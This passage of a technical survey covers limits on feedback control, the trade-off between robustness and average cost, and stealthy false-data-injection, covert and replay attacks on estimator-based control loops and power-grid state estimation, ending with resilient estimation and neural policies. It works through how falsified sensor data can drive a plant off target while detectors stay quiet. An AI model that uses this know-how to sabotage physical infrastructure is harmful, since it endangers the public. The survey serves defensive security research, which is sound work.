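Both kinds of controller performed worse as the floor rose, and image noise did more harm when more of the pole was hidden. The typical error in the position estimated from colour images was only 0.25 percent of the position's range. The learned policy, which received the last 200 position estimates, took longer to train on the harder versions. Xu and colleagues suspect that only a nearly optimal policy earns enough reward there to learn from. The H-infinity method needed only a few hundred samples in every setting, and more data did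 not improve it.

The bound does not make the failures with 30 percent hidden unavoidable, though. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues fitted the plant model to the full state and designed an H-infinity controller from it. With the same 30 percent hidden and the same colour images, this controller recovered from tilts of up to 6.3 degrees, while the episodes in the table started with tilts of at most 2.9 degrees and small random speeds. So a controller could balance the pole from such tilts, but neither learning from rewards nor fitting a model to the visible point produced one. The bound predicts the order of difficulty well, but not how much of each failure was avoidable.

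### Can a nonlinear controller escape?

Bode's integral and the pole-zero bound, as stated above, assume a linear controller, and a neural policy is nonlinear. For the scalar plant, a simple attack gives a bound on the energy gain without that assumption. Suppose the state starts at a small deviation and the attacker makes the sensor read zero at every step, so that d(t) = −x(t). A controller that applies no input when the plant is at rest and the reading is zero also applies none here, because it receives the same readings, so the state grows by a fifth at every step. The attacker stops after N steps. The state's energy up to that moment contains one more term than the energy of the errors, and each term is 1.44 times the one before. As N increases, the ratio of state energy to error energy approaches 1.44, so the closed-loop gain is at least its square root, 1.2. The argument works for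 any such network, with or without memory.

Khargonekar and Poolla proved in 1986 that, for a linear plant whose behaviour doesn't change with time, no nonlinear or time-varying controller achieves a smaller worst-case energy gain than linear controllers can.

The result assumes that the plant is known. If the scalar plant's actuator may be wired backwards, so that the plant receives either u or −u, no linear controller with fixed coefficients stabilises both versions. A nonlinear controller with an exact sensor can find the right sign by trial and error, like the hybrid controller for Freeman's plant. Learned policies can therefore have an advantage over linear controllers when the plant is uncertain or nonlinear, but not against sensor error on a known linear plant.

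Information theory gives limits that cover even more controllers. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, allow any causal controller, meaning one that uses only present and past readings, and name learned controllers explicitly. The plant is linear, and a random disturbance adds to the control action. They prove that the largest size of the plant's total input (control plus disturbance) is at least

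½·(product of the unstable poles)·2^h,

where h is the entropy, in bits, of the next disturbance given all the earlier ones. Entropy measures how unpredictable the disturbance is, and feedback can only remove what it can predict.

For the scalar plant with independent disturbances spread uniformly between −W and W, 2^h is 2W and the bound is 1.2W. The true minimum is 2.2W, because the state must reach at least W, and from there the controller has to push back by 1.2W to cancel the growth and leave room for the next disturbance, which can add another W in the same direction as the push. Lower bounds, like upper bounds, can therefore be loose. Fang and Zhu also bound the plant's output, and that bound is exact here, since the state must reach W and k = 1.2 with a perfect sensor keeps it within W.

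These theorems don't fully cover an attacker. They require the disturbance to be independent of the plant's starting state, but an attacker may react to the state. Their bound also drops to zero for a constant offset, which is perfectly predictable and so has an entropy of minus infinity. Finally, they assume the disturbance enters at the actuator. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) covers a disturbance at the sensor and allows the plant to be any causal system. The bound then loses its factor for unstable poles and applies to the sensor reading. It shows that the reading can't be less noisy than the unpredictable part of the sensor's own noise, but it gives no lower bound for the state.

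### The price of robustness on average

For linear plants, researchers have proved upper and lower bounds on how much designing for the worst disturbance raises the average cost. Lee and colleagues compare the controller that is best on average with one designed to keep the worst-case gain below γ, when both read the state exactly and face only random disturbances. The robust controller's extra average cost is at most proportional to 1/γ⁴. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* gives a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate. Both results hold only when γ is large enough.

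The scalar plant illustrates this, using the earlier game between controller and disturbance with λ = γ².

| λ | Controller gain k | Average cost per step, random disturbances | Worst cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.79 | 1.95 | 4.63 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.97 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 3.15 |
| 2.44 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Doubling λ from 10 to 20 cuts the extra average cost from 0.016 to 0.004, close to the factor of 4 the theory predicts. At λ = 4, the design achieves two thirds of the possible worst-case improvement and raises the average cost by 6 percent. Achieving the full improvement raises it by 25 percent.

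The trade-off also depends on how well the actuator can steer the plant. The upper bound grows as the plant becomes harder to control, and the lower bound grows when disturbances build up easily under the controller that is best on average. If the scalar plant's actuator has only 30 percent of its original strength, the most robust controller's average cost is 130 percent higher than the best controller's, instead of 25 percent higher. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* proves similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy readings, with sensor quality in place of actuator strength. In its simulations with incomplete measurements, weak actuators and weak sensors made each other's effects worse, but its proofs cover control and estimation only separately.

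Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that the estimator alone faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to sensor noise. They consider linear estimators that correct a model's prediction by a fixed gain times the innovation, and define sensitivity as the rate at which an estimator's average squared error grows when the sensor becomes noisier than expected. The lowest achievable sensitivity strictly decreases as the designer accepts a larger error under normal conditions. The Kalman filter, which has the smallest normal error, is the most sensitive estimator on this trade-off curve. For a stable plant, the least sensitive estimator ignores the sensor.

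For a plant that keeps 0.9 of its state at each step, with process and sensor noise both of variance 1, the Kalman filter uses a gain of 0.60 and has a mean squared error of 0.60. A filter with a more cautious gain of 0.3 has an error of 0.96. If the sensor noise turns out to have variance 4, the Kalman filter's error rises to 1.83, while the cautious filter's rises only to 1.41. The two filters have equal error at a sensor noise variance of about 2.4.

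Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle that follows a path using a camera. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked the path better under the expected noise, and the one with a robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times larger. The trade-off persisted when they took the camera's error distributions from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather, even though those errors weren't Gaussian.

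The paper's title is broader than its theorem. The theorem covers only estimators with one fixed gain, so it doesn't rule out an estimator that detects the rain and changes its gain. It also concerns average error when the noise statistics change, which the researchers distinguish from the damage done by a single worst-case error.

### Conservatism and true limits

A guarantee can look weak because the proof is loose, the controller is poor, or no controller could do better. The scalar plant is simple enough to tell these causes apart.

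| Loop | Proven bound | True worst case | Smallest any controller can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.7, sum of past errors | 1.4ε | 1.4ε | 1.2ε |
| k = 0.7, peak bound from the H-infinity norm | 4.2ε | 1.4ε | 1.2ε |
| k = 0.7 plus a memoryless residual policy of slope up to 0.2 | 3ε | 1.67ε | 1.2ε |
| k = 0.7, reading arrives one step late | 4.1ε | 4.1ε | 1.44ε |

The first two numbers in a row differ because the proof is conservative, and a better proof can remove that difference. The second and third differ because of the choice of controller. This difference is large in the last row, where a controller that predicts the current state from the delayed reading and its own last action, then cancels the predicted state, lowers the worst case from 4.1ε to 1.44ε.

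Losses from Lipschitz limits likewise come partly from the controller's design and partly from the plant. Most of the spectrally normalized policy's loss in Pong came from how its layers were built, whereas the scalar plant itself requires a slope of at least 0.2 from any memoryless policy.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) shows that small-gain arguments for camera-based control cannot, in general, be made less conservative. For one class of loops, the small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a weaker condition would admit a loop that fails. The sensor errors in these loops depend on the state, as they do in the scalar loop whose sensor reads too low, where the small-gain limit was also exact.

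Changing the hardware can lower the values in the last column of the table, but improving the control algorithm can't. If the controller samples the scalar plant twice as often, the deviation grows by only 9.5 percent between readings and the floor falls from 1.2ε to 1.095ε. A more accurate sensor lowers ε. In the balancing task, pointing the camera at the top of the pole removes the hidden motion and the extra amplification that comes with it.

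## Stealthy false data against estimator-based control

A more accurate sensor lowers ε only if its readings reach the controller unaltered. An intruder who can rewrite a reading can make the error any size. The one defence conventional control loops have against grossly wrong readings is an alarm that sounds when a reading differs too much from the value predicted by a model of the plant. An attacker who knows the model can often falsify readings without triggering the alarm.

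### The estimator and its alarm

As in Doyle's example, the controller in the standard loop acts on an estimate x̂, which is repeatedly corrected using the innovation (the reading minus the prediction). For the scalar plant with a = 1.2, the estimator predicts the next state as 1.2·x̂ + u and adds 0.7 times the innovation. The controller applies u = −0.7·x̂, and the two gains are equal only by coincidence. Unlike Doyle's example, this loop also has an alarm that compares the size of each innovation with a threshold.

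The Kalman filter has an estimator gain of 0.7 when random load disturbances have a variance of 0.4 and sensor noise has a variance of 0.3. The innovations then have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent from one step to the next. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds falsely about once in 370 steps. If the sensor suddenly reads 5 too high, the innovation jumps by 5 and the alarm almost certainly sounds.

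### False data that match a possible state of the grid

The weakness of such alarms is easiest to see in a static system. Power-grid operators estimate the voltage angles at the grid's junctions (buses) from many meters at once. In the simplified linear model they often use, the readings are z = H·x + e, where x is the list of angles, e is a small measurement error, and the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the impedance of its lines. The estimate x̂ is the state whose predicted readings H·x̂ are closest to the actual ones. The alarm sounds if the mismatch, ‖z − H·x̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

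Suppose a small grid has two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂, and three meters that read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the angles are 3 and 1, the meters read 3, 1 and 2. An attacker who changes only the first reading to 6 creates a contradiction, because 6 − 1 is not 2. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 5, the readings fit angles of 6 and 1 with zero mismatch.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, called this false data injection. They proved that if the false data equal H·c for some list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by c and the mismatch doesn't change. The alarm therefore responds as it would have without the attack, whatever its threshold.

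The full version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), reports how many meters an attacker would have to control in standard simulated grids. The largest grid has 300 buses and 1,122 meters.

| Attacker's aim on the 300-bus grid | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any error in the estimated state | 4 |
| A chosen error in any one variable, others free to change | At most 27 |
| A chosen error in any one variable, others unchanged | Fewer than 40 |
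| Chosen errors in ten variables, others unchanged | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were also enough in the four smaller grids, because most grid variables affect only a few nearby meters. When the attacker couldn't choose the meters and instead controlled a random 30 percent of them, an attack was possible only about 60 percent of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10 percent on a 118-bus grid.

Liu and colleagues note that the attack has practical limits. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are also in protected substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect, and experienced operators might notice something odd.

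### An error that grows while the alarm stays quiet

In a feedback loop the plant keeps moving, so false data must match a possible motion. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, give the equations for a general linear plant. For the scalar plant, let E be the extra estimation error that the attack causes (true state minus estimate) and q the change it causes in the innovation. Then

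E(t+1) = 1.2·E(t) − 0.7·q(t+1).

The factor 1.2 is the plant's growth, and the second term is the estimator's correction. With an uncorrupted sensor, q(t+1) equals 1.2·E(t), so the correction removes 70 percent of that error and leaves 0.36·E(t).

Now suppose the attacker adds −1.2·E(t) − 0.1 to the reading. The first part cancels the evidence of the existing error, and the second leaves q at −0.1. The correction no longer opposes the growth, and

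E(t+1) = 1.2·E(t) + 0.07, so E(t) = 0.35·(1.2^t − 1).

| Step | Change in innovation | Size of false data | Estimation error E | Shift in true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Meanwhile the estimate shifts by at most 0.14 and the readings that reach the controller by at most 0.17, so the plant appears to be near its target. The attack doesn't contradict the earlier worst-case bounds, because those cover only errors within a fixed ε and the false data grow to about 13 by step 20.

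The shift of 0.1 raises the alarm rate from one step in 370 to one in 353. An alarm could instead add up innovations over time, but over the first 20 steps even the best possible test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would catch this attack only 12 percent of the time. Over 1,000 steps it would almost certainly catch the attack, but the plant would have been lost long before then.

Making the alarm more sensitive only delays the error. If the attacker has to keep the innovation's change to 0.01 instead of 0.1, the error reaches 13 about 13 steps later. Retuning the loop doesn't help either, because the controller gain does not appear in the equation for E and the estimator gain only scales the attacker's small push. A Youla policy, whose network receives only the innovation, would have almost no signal to react to.

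### When stealthy damage is unlimited

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a linear plant with a Kalman filter, an LQG controller and a failure detector. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise the plant without setting off the detector. They have since acknowledged that the proof of one theorem in the paper is wrong, although the statement is correct. Sui and colleagues prove a general condition that also allows for attacks on actuators. When the attacker controls only sensors, it has three parts:

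- The plant has a mode, meaning a pattern of motion, that does not die out without control.
- Every sensor that responds to this mode is under the attacker's control.
- False readings can push the estimation error into this pattern.

The scalar plant meets all three if the attacker controls its only sensor. If a second, uncompromised sensor measured the same quantity, the condition would no longer hold, because that sensor's readings would reveal the growing state.

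Sui and colleagues give the example of an object whose velocity adds to its position at every step, with one sensor for position and one for velocity. The object's position never returns to its old value by itself, and a constant position error does not change the velocity. An attacker who controls the position sensor can therefore create an unlimited error. With the estimator gains in the paper, an innovation change of 1 adds 1.6 to the position error at each step. An attacker who controls only the velocity sensor can do limited damage, because a large error would show up in the readings of the uncompromised position sensor.

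On a stable plant, stealthy false readings can cause only a bounded error. If a = 0.8, the equation becomes E(t+1) = 0.8·E(t) − 0.7·q(t+1), and a change of 0.1 in the innovation can produce an error of at most 0.07/0.2 = 0.35. Sui and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every linear plant that fails the condition. The bound can still be large. For a slow plant with a = 0.99, it is 7.

This boundary between stable and unstable plants depends on the estimator and the alarm. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) reports that, outside the Kalman-filter setting, a plant that isn't unstable can also suffer unbounded error over time.

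### Covert attacks and what the attacker must know

An attacker who controls both the actuators and the sensors does not need the plant to be unstable. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes a covert attack in which the attacker steers the plant and removes the effect from the sensor readings, so the controller cannot detect the attack.

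Take the stable plant with a = 0.8 and suppose the attacker adds 1 to every action. The attacker also runs a model of the effect,

s(t+1) = 0.8·s(t) + 1,

and subtracts s from every reading. The plant moves 5 units from its target, and the innovation doesn't change at all. In Sui and colleagues' two-sensor example, the equivalent attacker controls three signals (one actuator and two sensors), while the alarm has only two readings to work from. Some combination of the three signals therefore always leaves both readings consistent.

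The subtraction is only as accurate as the attacker's model. If the attacker believes a is 0.78, the modelled effect settles at 4.5, and the uncancelled part acts on the visible loop like a load disturbance of 0.09. That would be hard to notice among random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.6, but a larger model error or a larger attack would be easier to detect.

Attackers without a model can instead use a replay attack, in which they record readings during normal operation and play them back while they interfere with the actuators. Stuxnet, the computer virus discovered in 2010, worked similarly. Sui and colleagues describe how it replaced measurements from centrifuges with normal-looking data while it destroyed the machines.

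| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| False data in a static grid estimate | A suitable set of meters | The grid's current layout and line properties |
| Growing estimation error | Every sensor that responds to an unstable mode | The plant model and the estimator gain |
| Covert attack | Sensors and actuators | An accurate plant model |
| Replay | Sensors and actuators | Recordings of normal operation |

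*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies such attacks by three resources: knowledge of the system, the data an attacker can read, and the signals an attacker can change. It illustrates several of the attacks on a laboratory process with four water tanks and a wireless network.

To find the worst case, the theory makes the strong assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) objects that such results have limited bearing on adversaries without privileged knowledge. However, *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) cites experiments on power-system control software in which attackers with limited model knowledge stayed undetected.

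### Learned perception and neural controllers

The linear results don't automatically transfer to a policy that steers from camera images. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) extends the analysis to nonlinear plants. It covers modular controllers, in which a neural network estimates part of the state from images and passes it to a conventional controller, and end-to-end controllers, in which one network turns images directly into actions. Deep reinforcement learning can produce the second type.

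They also define stealth without reference to any particular alarm. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. A weaker version allows the best detector a small advantage, defined as its chance of detecting the attack minus its chance of a false alarm. They bound this advantage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attacked readings differ statistically from normal ones.

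The attack makes the plant appear to be in a false state, equal to the true state minus a shift s. The shift starts small and grows exactly according to the plant's own dynamics. The false state therefore obeys the same closed-loop equations as an unattacked plant that began slightly off target. The controller brings the false state back to the target while the true state drifts away.

If the shift in the scalar loop starts at 0.1 and grows by 20 percent per step, it exceeds 13 by step 28. The innovation changes by 0.1 at first, then by 0.036, then by 0.013. With the Gaussian noise described earlier, the best possible detector would have an advantage of only about 4 percentage points, however long it ran. This version of the attack requires knowing the plant model but not the estimator gain.

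Stealthy attacks are harder on nonlinear plants than on linear ones, because an attacker's stealth can depend on having a precise running estimate of the state. For the earlier plant x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t), a shift of s becomes s·(2x − s) one step later, so its growth depends on the true state. Khazraei and colleagues show that an attacker with a precise estimate can come arbitrarily close to perfect stealth. Without one, stealth depends on how well the loop performs when it is not under attack and on how much damage the attacker wants to do.

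Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for a stealthy attack. The faster the closed loop returns to its target, the more easily it satisfies them, because the false state settles sooner. The plant's instability without control determines how much damage follows. Good tuning therefore does not by itself make a classical loop secure, and on a nonlinear plant it can help hide the attack.

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, state a similar result in terms of pairs of runs. If any two runs of the closed loop converge exponentially, but two runs of the plant without control can drift apart, then an attacker with complete knowledge can mount a stealthy and damaging attack. The recurrent networks in the Youla designs have this convergence property, called contraction, by construction. Contraction helps against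 ordinary disturbances, but it also makes the false run look like a normal one.

Certificates for the network don't address this problem, because the policy receives readings typical of normal operation and responds to them correctly. The attack would work just as well against a policy with a small Lipschitz constant, provided the policy stabilises the plant.

For cameras, the attacker has to supply images that show the false state, which in lane keeping means shifting the view sideways. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the attacker can replace the images digitally, since physical tricks may not give enough control. The attacker may also have to falsify readings from other sensors, such as motion sensors, so that they agree with the images. This makes the attack harder to carry out than placing a misleading sticker on a road sign, but also harder to detect.

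Newer work brings the controller into the analysis. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, compute worst-case stealthy attacks on nonlinear plants, then set up a game between attacker and controller. The game penalizes attacks for their detectability, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than for the energy of the disturbance as in the H-infinity game. They find both players' strategies by random simulation and test them on wheeled-vehicle navigation and cruise control, where the controller can adapt to reduce the damage.

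*GUARDIAN* (2026) proposes a safety filter for plants whose state a neural network estimates from sensor data that an adversary may alter. It assumes that the estimate stays within a fixed distance of the true state, and that engineers can determine this distance by calibration after training. Calibration on unaltered readings can't establish that bound when an attacker can choose the readings freely. In the scalar example, the estimation error passes 13 while the innovations still look normal, so justifying the bound would also require a restriction on what the attacker can change.

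## Bounded disturbances and intelligent attackers

The stealthy attack on the scalar plant pushed the state about 13 units from its target, although the loop had a proven bound. An engineer who relies on such a bound for security is making this argument:

- The sensor errors lie in a known set, for example all errors up to ε.
- The plant lies in a known set, for example the single plant with a = 1.2.
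- For every plant and every sequence of errors in those sets, the response stays below a bound, for example 1.4ε.
- Therefore no attacker can push the plant past the bound.

The argument is valid, and the claim about the response is a theorem. The theorem covers the most harmful sequence of errors in the set, so it allows for an intelligent attacker. When H-infinity control is read as a game, an opponent picks that sequence. If the conclusion is wrong, the attacker must have gone outside one of the two sets.

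### Where the sets come from

The value of ε usually comes from a data sheet. A specification such as "accurate to 0.5 °C" describes the error of a working thermometer, not how far an intruder can change its reading. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) make this objection to robust control in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, arguing that disturbances in a security setting "will typically be adversarial and therefore cannot be assumed bounded".

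If an attack makes the sensor always read zero, the deviation grows by a fifth per step. Suppose it starts at 0.1. Each sensor error is as large as the current deviation, so the next deviation is 1.2 times the largest error so far, which is within the proven factor of 1.4. But the error passes 0.5 at the ninth step, and the deviation reaches 24 by the thirtieth. This doesn't contradict the 1.4ε bound, because the attacker exceeds the limit ε on sensor error.

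Under the growing stealthy attack, the deviation also stayed within the loop's proven bound, whose factor is 1.96 because of the estimator. By step 20 the false data were so large that the bound allowed a deviation of about 26, twice what the attack had caused.

An intruder who can reach the actuators can also invalidate the assumed set of plants. Fawzi and colleagues describe an attack on a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. The attacker broke into the valve controllers and released a million litres of sewage, which a bound on sensor error does not cover.

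Security researchers limit the attacker in other ways. Fawzi and colleagues limit the number of sensors under attack but allow the false values to be anything. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that mostly assumes an attacker who knows the plant, the controller, the alarm and its threshold, and who limits the attack only to avoid triggering the alarm. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues reason that operators can deal effectively with an attacker they have detected.

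That reasoning leaves out attackers who don't mind being caught. In the estimator-based loop, one reading that is 20 too high moves the estimate by 14 and the state by 9.8 at the next step. The reading trips the alarm, but it still moves the state unless the controller discards readings that do so.

### The ε-ball in certified policies

Certificates for neural policies have the same weakness. Most of them cover every reading within ε of the true one, a set called an ε-ball, which reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed from image classification. A small ε makes sense for images because a change too slight for a person to notice shouldn't change the label. But no person looks at a pressure reading on its way to a controller, and an intruder can send a very different number.

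The ε-ball is also centred on the true reading, which operators cannot see once an intruder has replaced it. In the growing attack, the false readings eventually fall outside an ε-ball of any size without looking unusual.

A total budget for the episode, as in policy smoothing, doesn't help much. The growing attack passes a budget of 0.2 at its second false reading, and its total reaches about 23 by step 20, far above the budgets for which the earlier certificates were useful.

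### Damage per unit of trace

One way to repair the argument is to limit how visible an attack is instead of how large it is. Teixeira, Sandberg and Johansson proposed such a measure in 2015, the output-to-output gain. Arnström and Teixeira (2025), in *Efficiently Computing the Cyclic Output-to-Output Gain*, define it for a linear loop that starts at rest. Let y_p be a signal that measures damage, and let y_r be the signal that the alarm watches, usually the innovation. The gain is

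the largest ‖y_p‖² over all attacks with ‖y_r‖² ≤ 1.

If y_r is the attack signal, this becomes the ordinary energy gain of H-infinity control. The table compares the two for an estimator that corrects by 0.7 times the innovation, and it measures damage by the estimation error. Both columns give ratios of sizes, so the right-hand column is the square root of the quantity defined above.

| Plant | Estimation error per unit of false data | Estimation error per unit of change in the innovation |
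|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| a = 0.99 | 1.00 | 70 |
| a = 1.2 | 1.09 | no finite bound |

The three plants are almost equally robust by the measure in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows that the unstable plant is vulnerable to stealthy attacks. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the gain is infinite if the path from the attack to the alarm has an unstable zero that the path from the attack to the damage lacks.

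An infinite gain is a useful warning, but an engineer can't use it to compare designs. The cyclic gain counts only attacks after which the loop returns to rest, so it includes the trace that appears when the attacker stops. It is 3.5 for both a = 1.2 and a = 0.8, but for a = 1.2 this is reassuring only if the plant survives until the attacker stops.

Another version limits the attack's energy as well as its trace. Anand and colleagues note that this keeps the gain finite for every stable closed loop. *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2025) uses such a limit for partly known plants. With this limit, the calculation again depends on assuming that the attack has a known maximum size.

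### States an attacker can reach unseen

An operator may care more about which states the plant can reach than about a ratio of energies. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines the hidden reachable set as all the states an attacker can drive the plant into with false sensor readings while staying hidden from the detector. The exact set is difficult to compute, so the paper encloses it in an ellipsoid.

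On the stable plant with a = 0.8, a steady change in the innovation eventually causes an estimation error 3.5 times as large. If the alarm sounds when the innovation exceeds 3, an attacker who holds it just below 3 can cause an error of 10.5, on top of the effect of ordinary disturbances. Lowering the threshold to 2 reduces this to 7, but if the innovations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, false alarms rise from one step in 370 to one in 22.

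The answer also depends on what "unseen" means. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that never trigger the alarm from attacks that trigger it no more often than usual. Under the looser definition, the attacker is permitted one alarm in 370 steps and can send a reading at that step that is wrong by any amount, so the reachable set is the whole state space, even for a stable plant.

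Engineers can shrink the reachable set by redesigning the loop. In the example, lowering the estimator gain from 0.7 to 0.2 cuts the reachable error from 10.5 to 3 at the same threshold. A gain of zero reduces the reachable error to zero, because the estimator no longer uses the sensor. Anand and colleagues point out this trivial solution, and *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) avoids it by requiring a guaranteed level of performance when there is no attack. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) rewrites an existing controller so that it behaves identically in normal operation but gives stealthy attackers a smaller reachable set.

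### Counting corrupted sensors

Secure state estimation places no limit on the size of false data and doesn't assume that the attacker avoids detection, but it requires enough uncompromised sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a controller can recover the exact state of a noise-free linear plant with q hijacked sensors if and only if any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, the attacker could make half of those sensors give the readings for the other state, and the controller couldn't tell which half was false.

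Recovering the true state therefore requires that the attacker control fewer than half the sensors, and for almost every linear plant this condition is sufficient. But ordinary machines can be exceptions. If the moving object from the earlier two-sensor example had one position sensor and four velocity sensors, an attacker who hijacked only the position sensor would hide the true position.

Suppose the scalar plant has three thermometers, each accurate to ε, and the controller uses the middle reading. If an attacker controls one thermometer, the middle reading still equals one of the two uncompromised readings or lies between them, so it is within ε of the truth. The 1.4ε bound therefore holds however large the false reading is. The bound fails if all three thermometers send their readings through the same compromised device.

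With many sensors, finding the smallest hijacked set consistent with the data is NP-hard, so Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster convex decoder that may tolerate fewer attacks. When too many sensors are corrupt to identify one state, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) computes every plausible state so that the controller can look for an action that is safe for all of them. If two sensors on the scalar plant read 4 and −4 and either could be false, no action guarantees a next deviation below 4.8.

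Engineers can also count how many components an attacker must control to attack without being detected. In Anand and colleagues' example of a standard 14-bus power grid, an undetectable attack on one generator requires compromising two components, while an undetectable attack on another requires six. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) computes this number from recorded data, without the plant's equations.

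### Enforcing a limit on the readings

A designer can also try to enforce the assumption about ε in the controller. A range limit replaces any reading beyond ±R with R or −R. On a stable plant, this bounds the state under every sensor attack. With a = 0.8 and a controller gain of 0.7, the push never exceeds 0.7R, so the state eventually stays within 3.5R. On the unstable plant, the limit achieves little because a false reading of zero is within any range. A limit on how fast readings may change is no better against the growing attack, which shifted the readings that reached the controller by at most 0.17.

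For an unstable plant, the limit must be set relative to something the attacker can't alter. Suppose the networked thermometer is accurate to 0.1, and a crude one, wired directly to the controller, is accurate to 2. The controller accepts networked readings within 2.1 of the crude one and moves any others to the nearest permitted value. Uncorrupted readings always pass. A hijacked reading, after this adjustment, can be wrong by at most 4.1, so the long-run bound is 0.14 in normal operation and 5.7 under attack. Using the crude thermometer alone would give a bound of 2.8 whether or not there is an attack.

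Anand and colleagues describe a related design with two controllers, one of which stabilises the plant without depending on the network. The clipped residual policy fits this pattern. If its baseline has protected sensors, an attacker who controls all of the neural network's inputs can raise the baseline's long-run bound by at most 0.2.

### The reply from robust control

The bound in a robust-control theorem covers errors from drifting thermometers, electrical interference and wrongly calibrated sensors. It also covers an attacker with limited means, such as someone who can warm a thermometer by a degree but can't rewrite its data. The theorems were never meant to cover an intruder with unlimited access.

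The theorem also gives a lower bound on the sensor error an attacker needs to cause damage. If the scalar loop starts at its target and damage begins at a deviation of 5, the attacker has to falsify some reading by more than 5/1.4, or about 3.6. The security engineer therefore has to make sure that no reading with an error that large can reach the controller. A loop with a smaller gain makes this easier because the attacker needs a larger error.

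Bounded attacks can still be too large for any controller. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) confines an attacker's false data to a scaled set and looks for scales at which no controller can guarantee that the state stays within its limits. When the scalar plant has exact readings and an actuator limited to ±1, and the attacker can add false data of up to W to each command, the threshold is W = 5/6. Above it, the attacker can drive the state away without limit, even if W is still below the actuator's limit of 1.

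### Learned controllers

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an output-to-output gain or a stealth-constrained reachable set for a deep neural policy. Anand and colleagues list nonlinear plants and data-driven control among the open problems. For data-driven control, they ask whether the worst-case attacker should have a plant model when the operator has none.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a bound on the energy gain from disturbance to plant state for neural controllers. The bound limits damage per unit of disturbance but does not account for an alarm. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when an agent that learns without a plant model can detect falsified feedback.

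Sensor counting has advanced further, partly because it doesn't require any analysis of the policy. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reconstructs the state for flight control when the attacker can spoof a limited number of sensors but is otherwise unrestricted. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint about mobile networks, applies this kind of condition to the monitor that switches from a learned policy to a verified fallback.

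Extending the output-to-output gain to neural policies may not need new theory. The output-to-output gain uses the same kind of inequality as the certified energy gain, with the energy of the innovation in place of the energy of the disturbance, so existing verifiers could probably check small cases. For an unstable linear plant whose only sensor is hijacked, the gain is already known to be infinite for every policy, because the choice of controller doesn't affect the estimation error.
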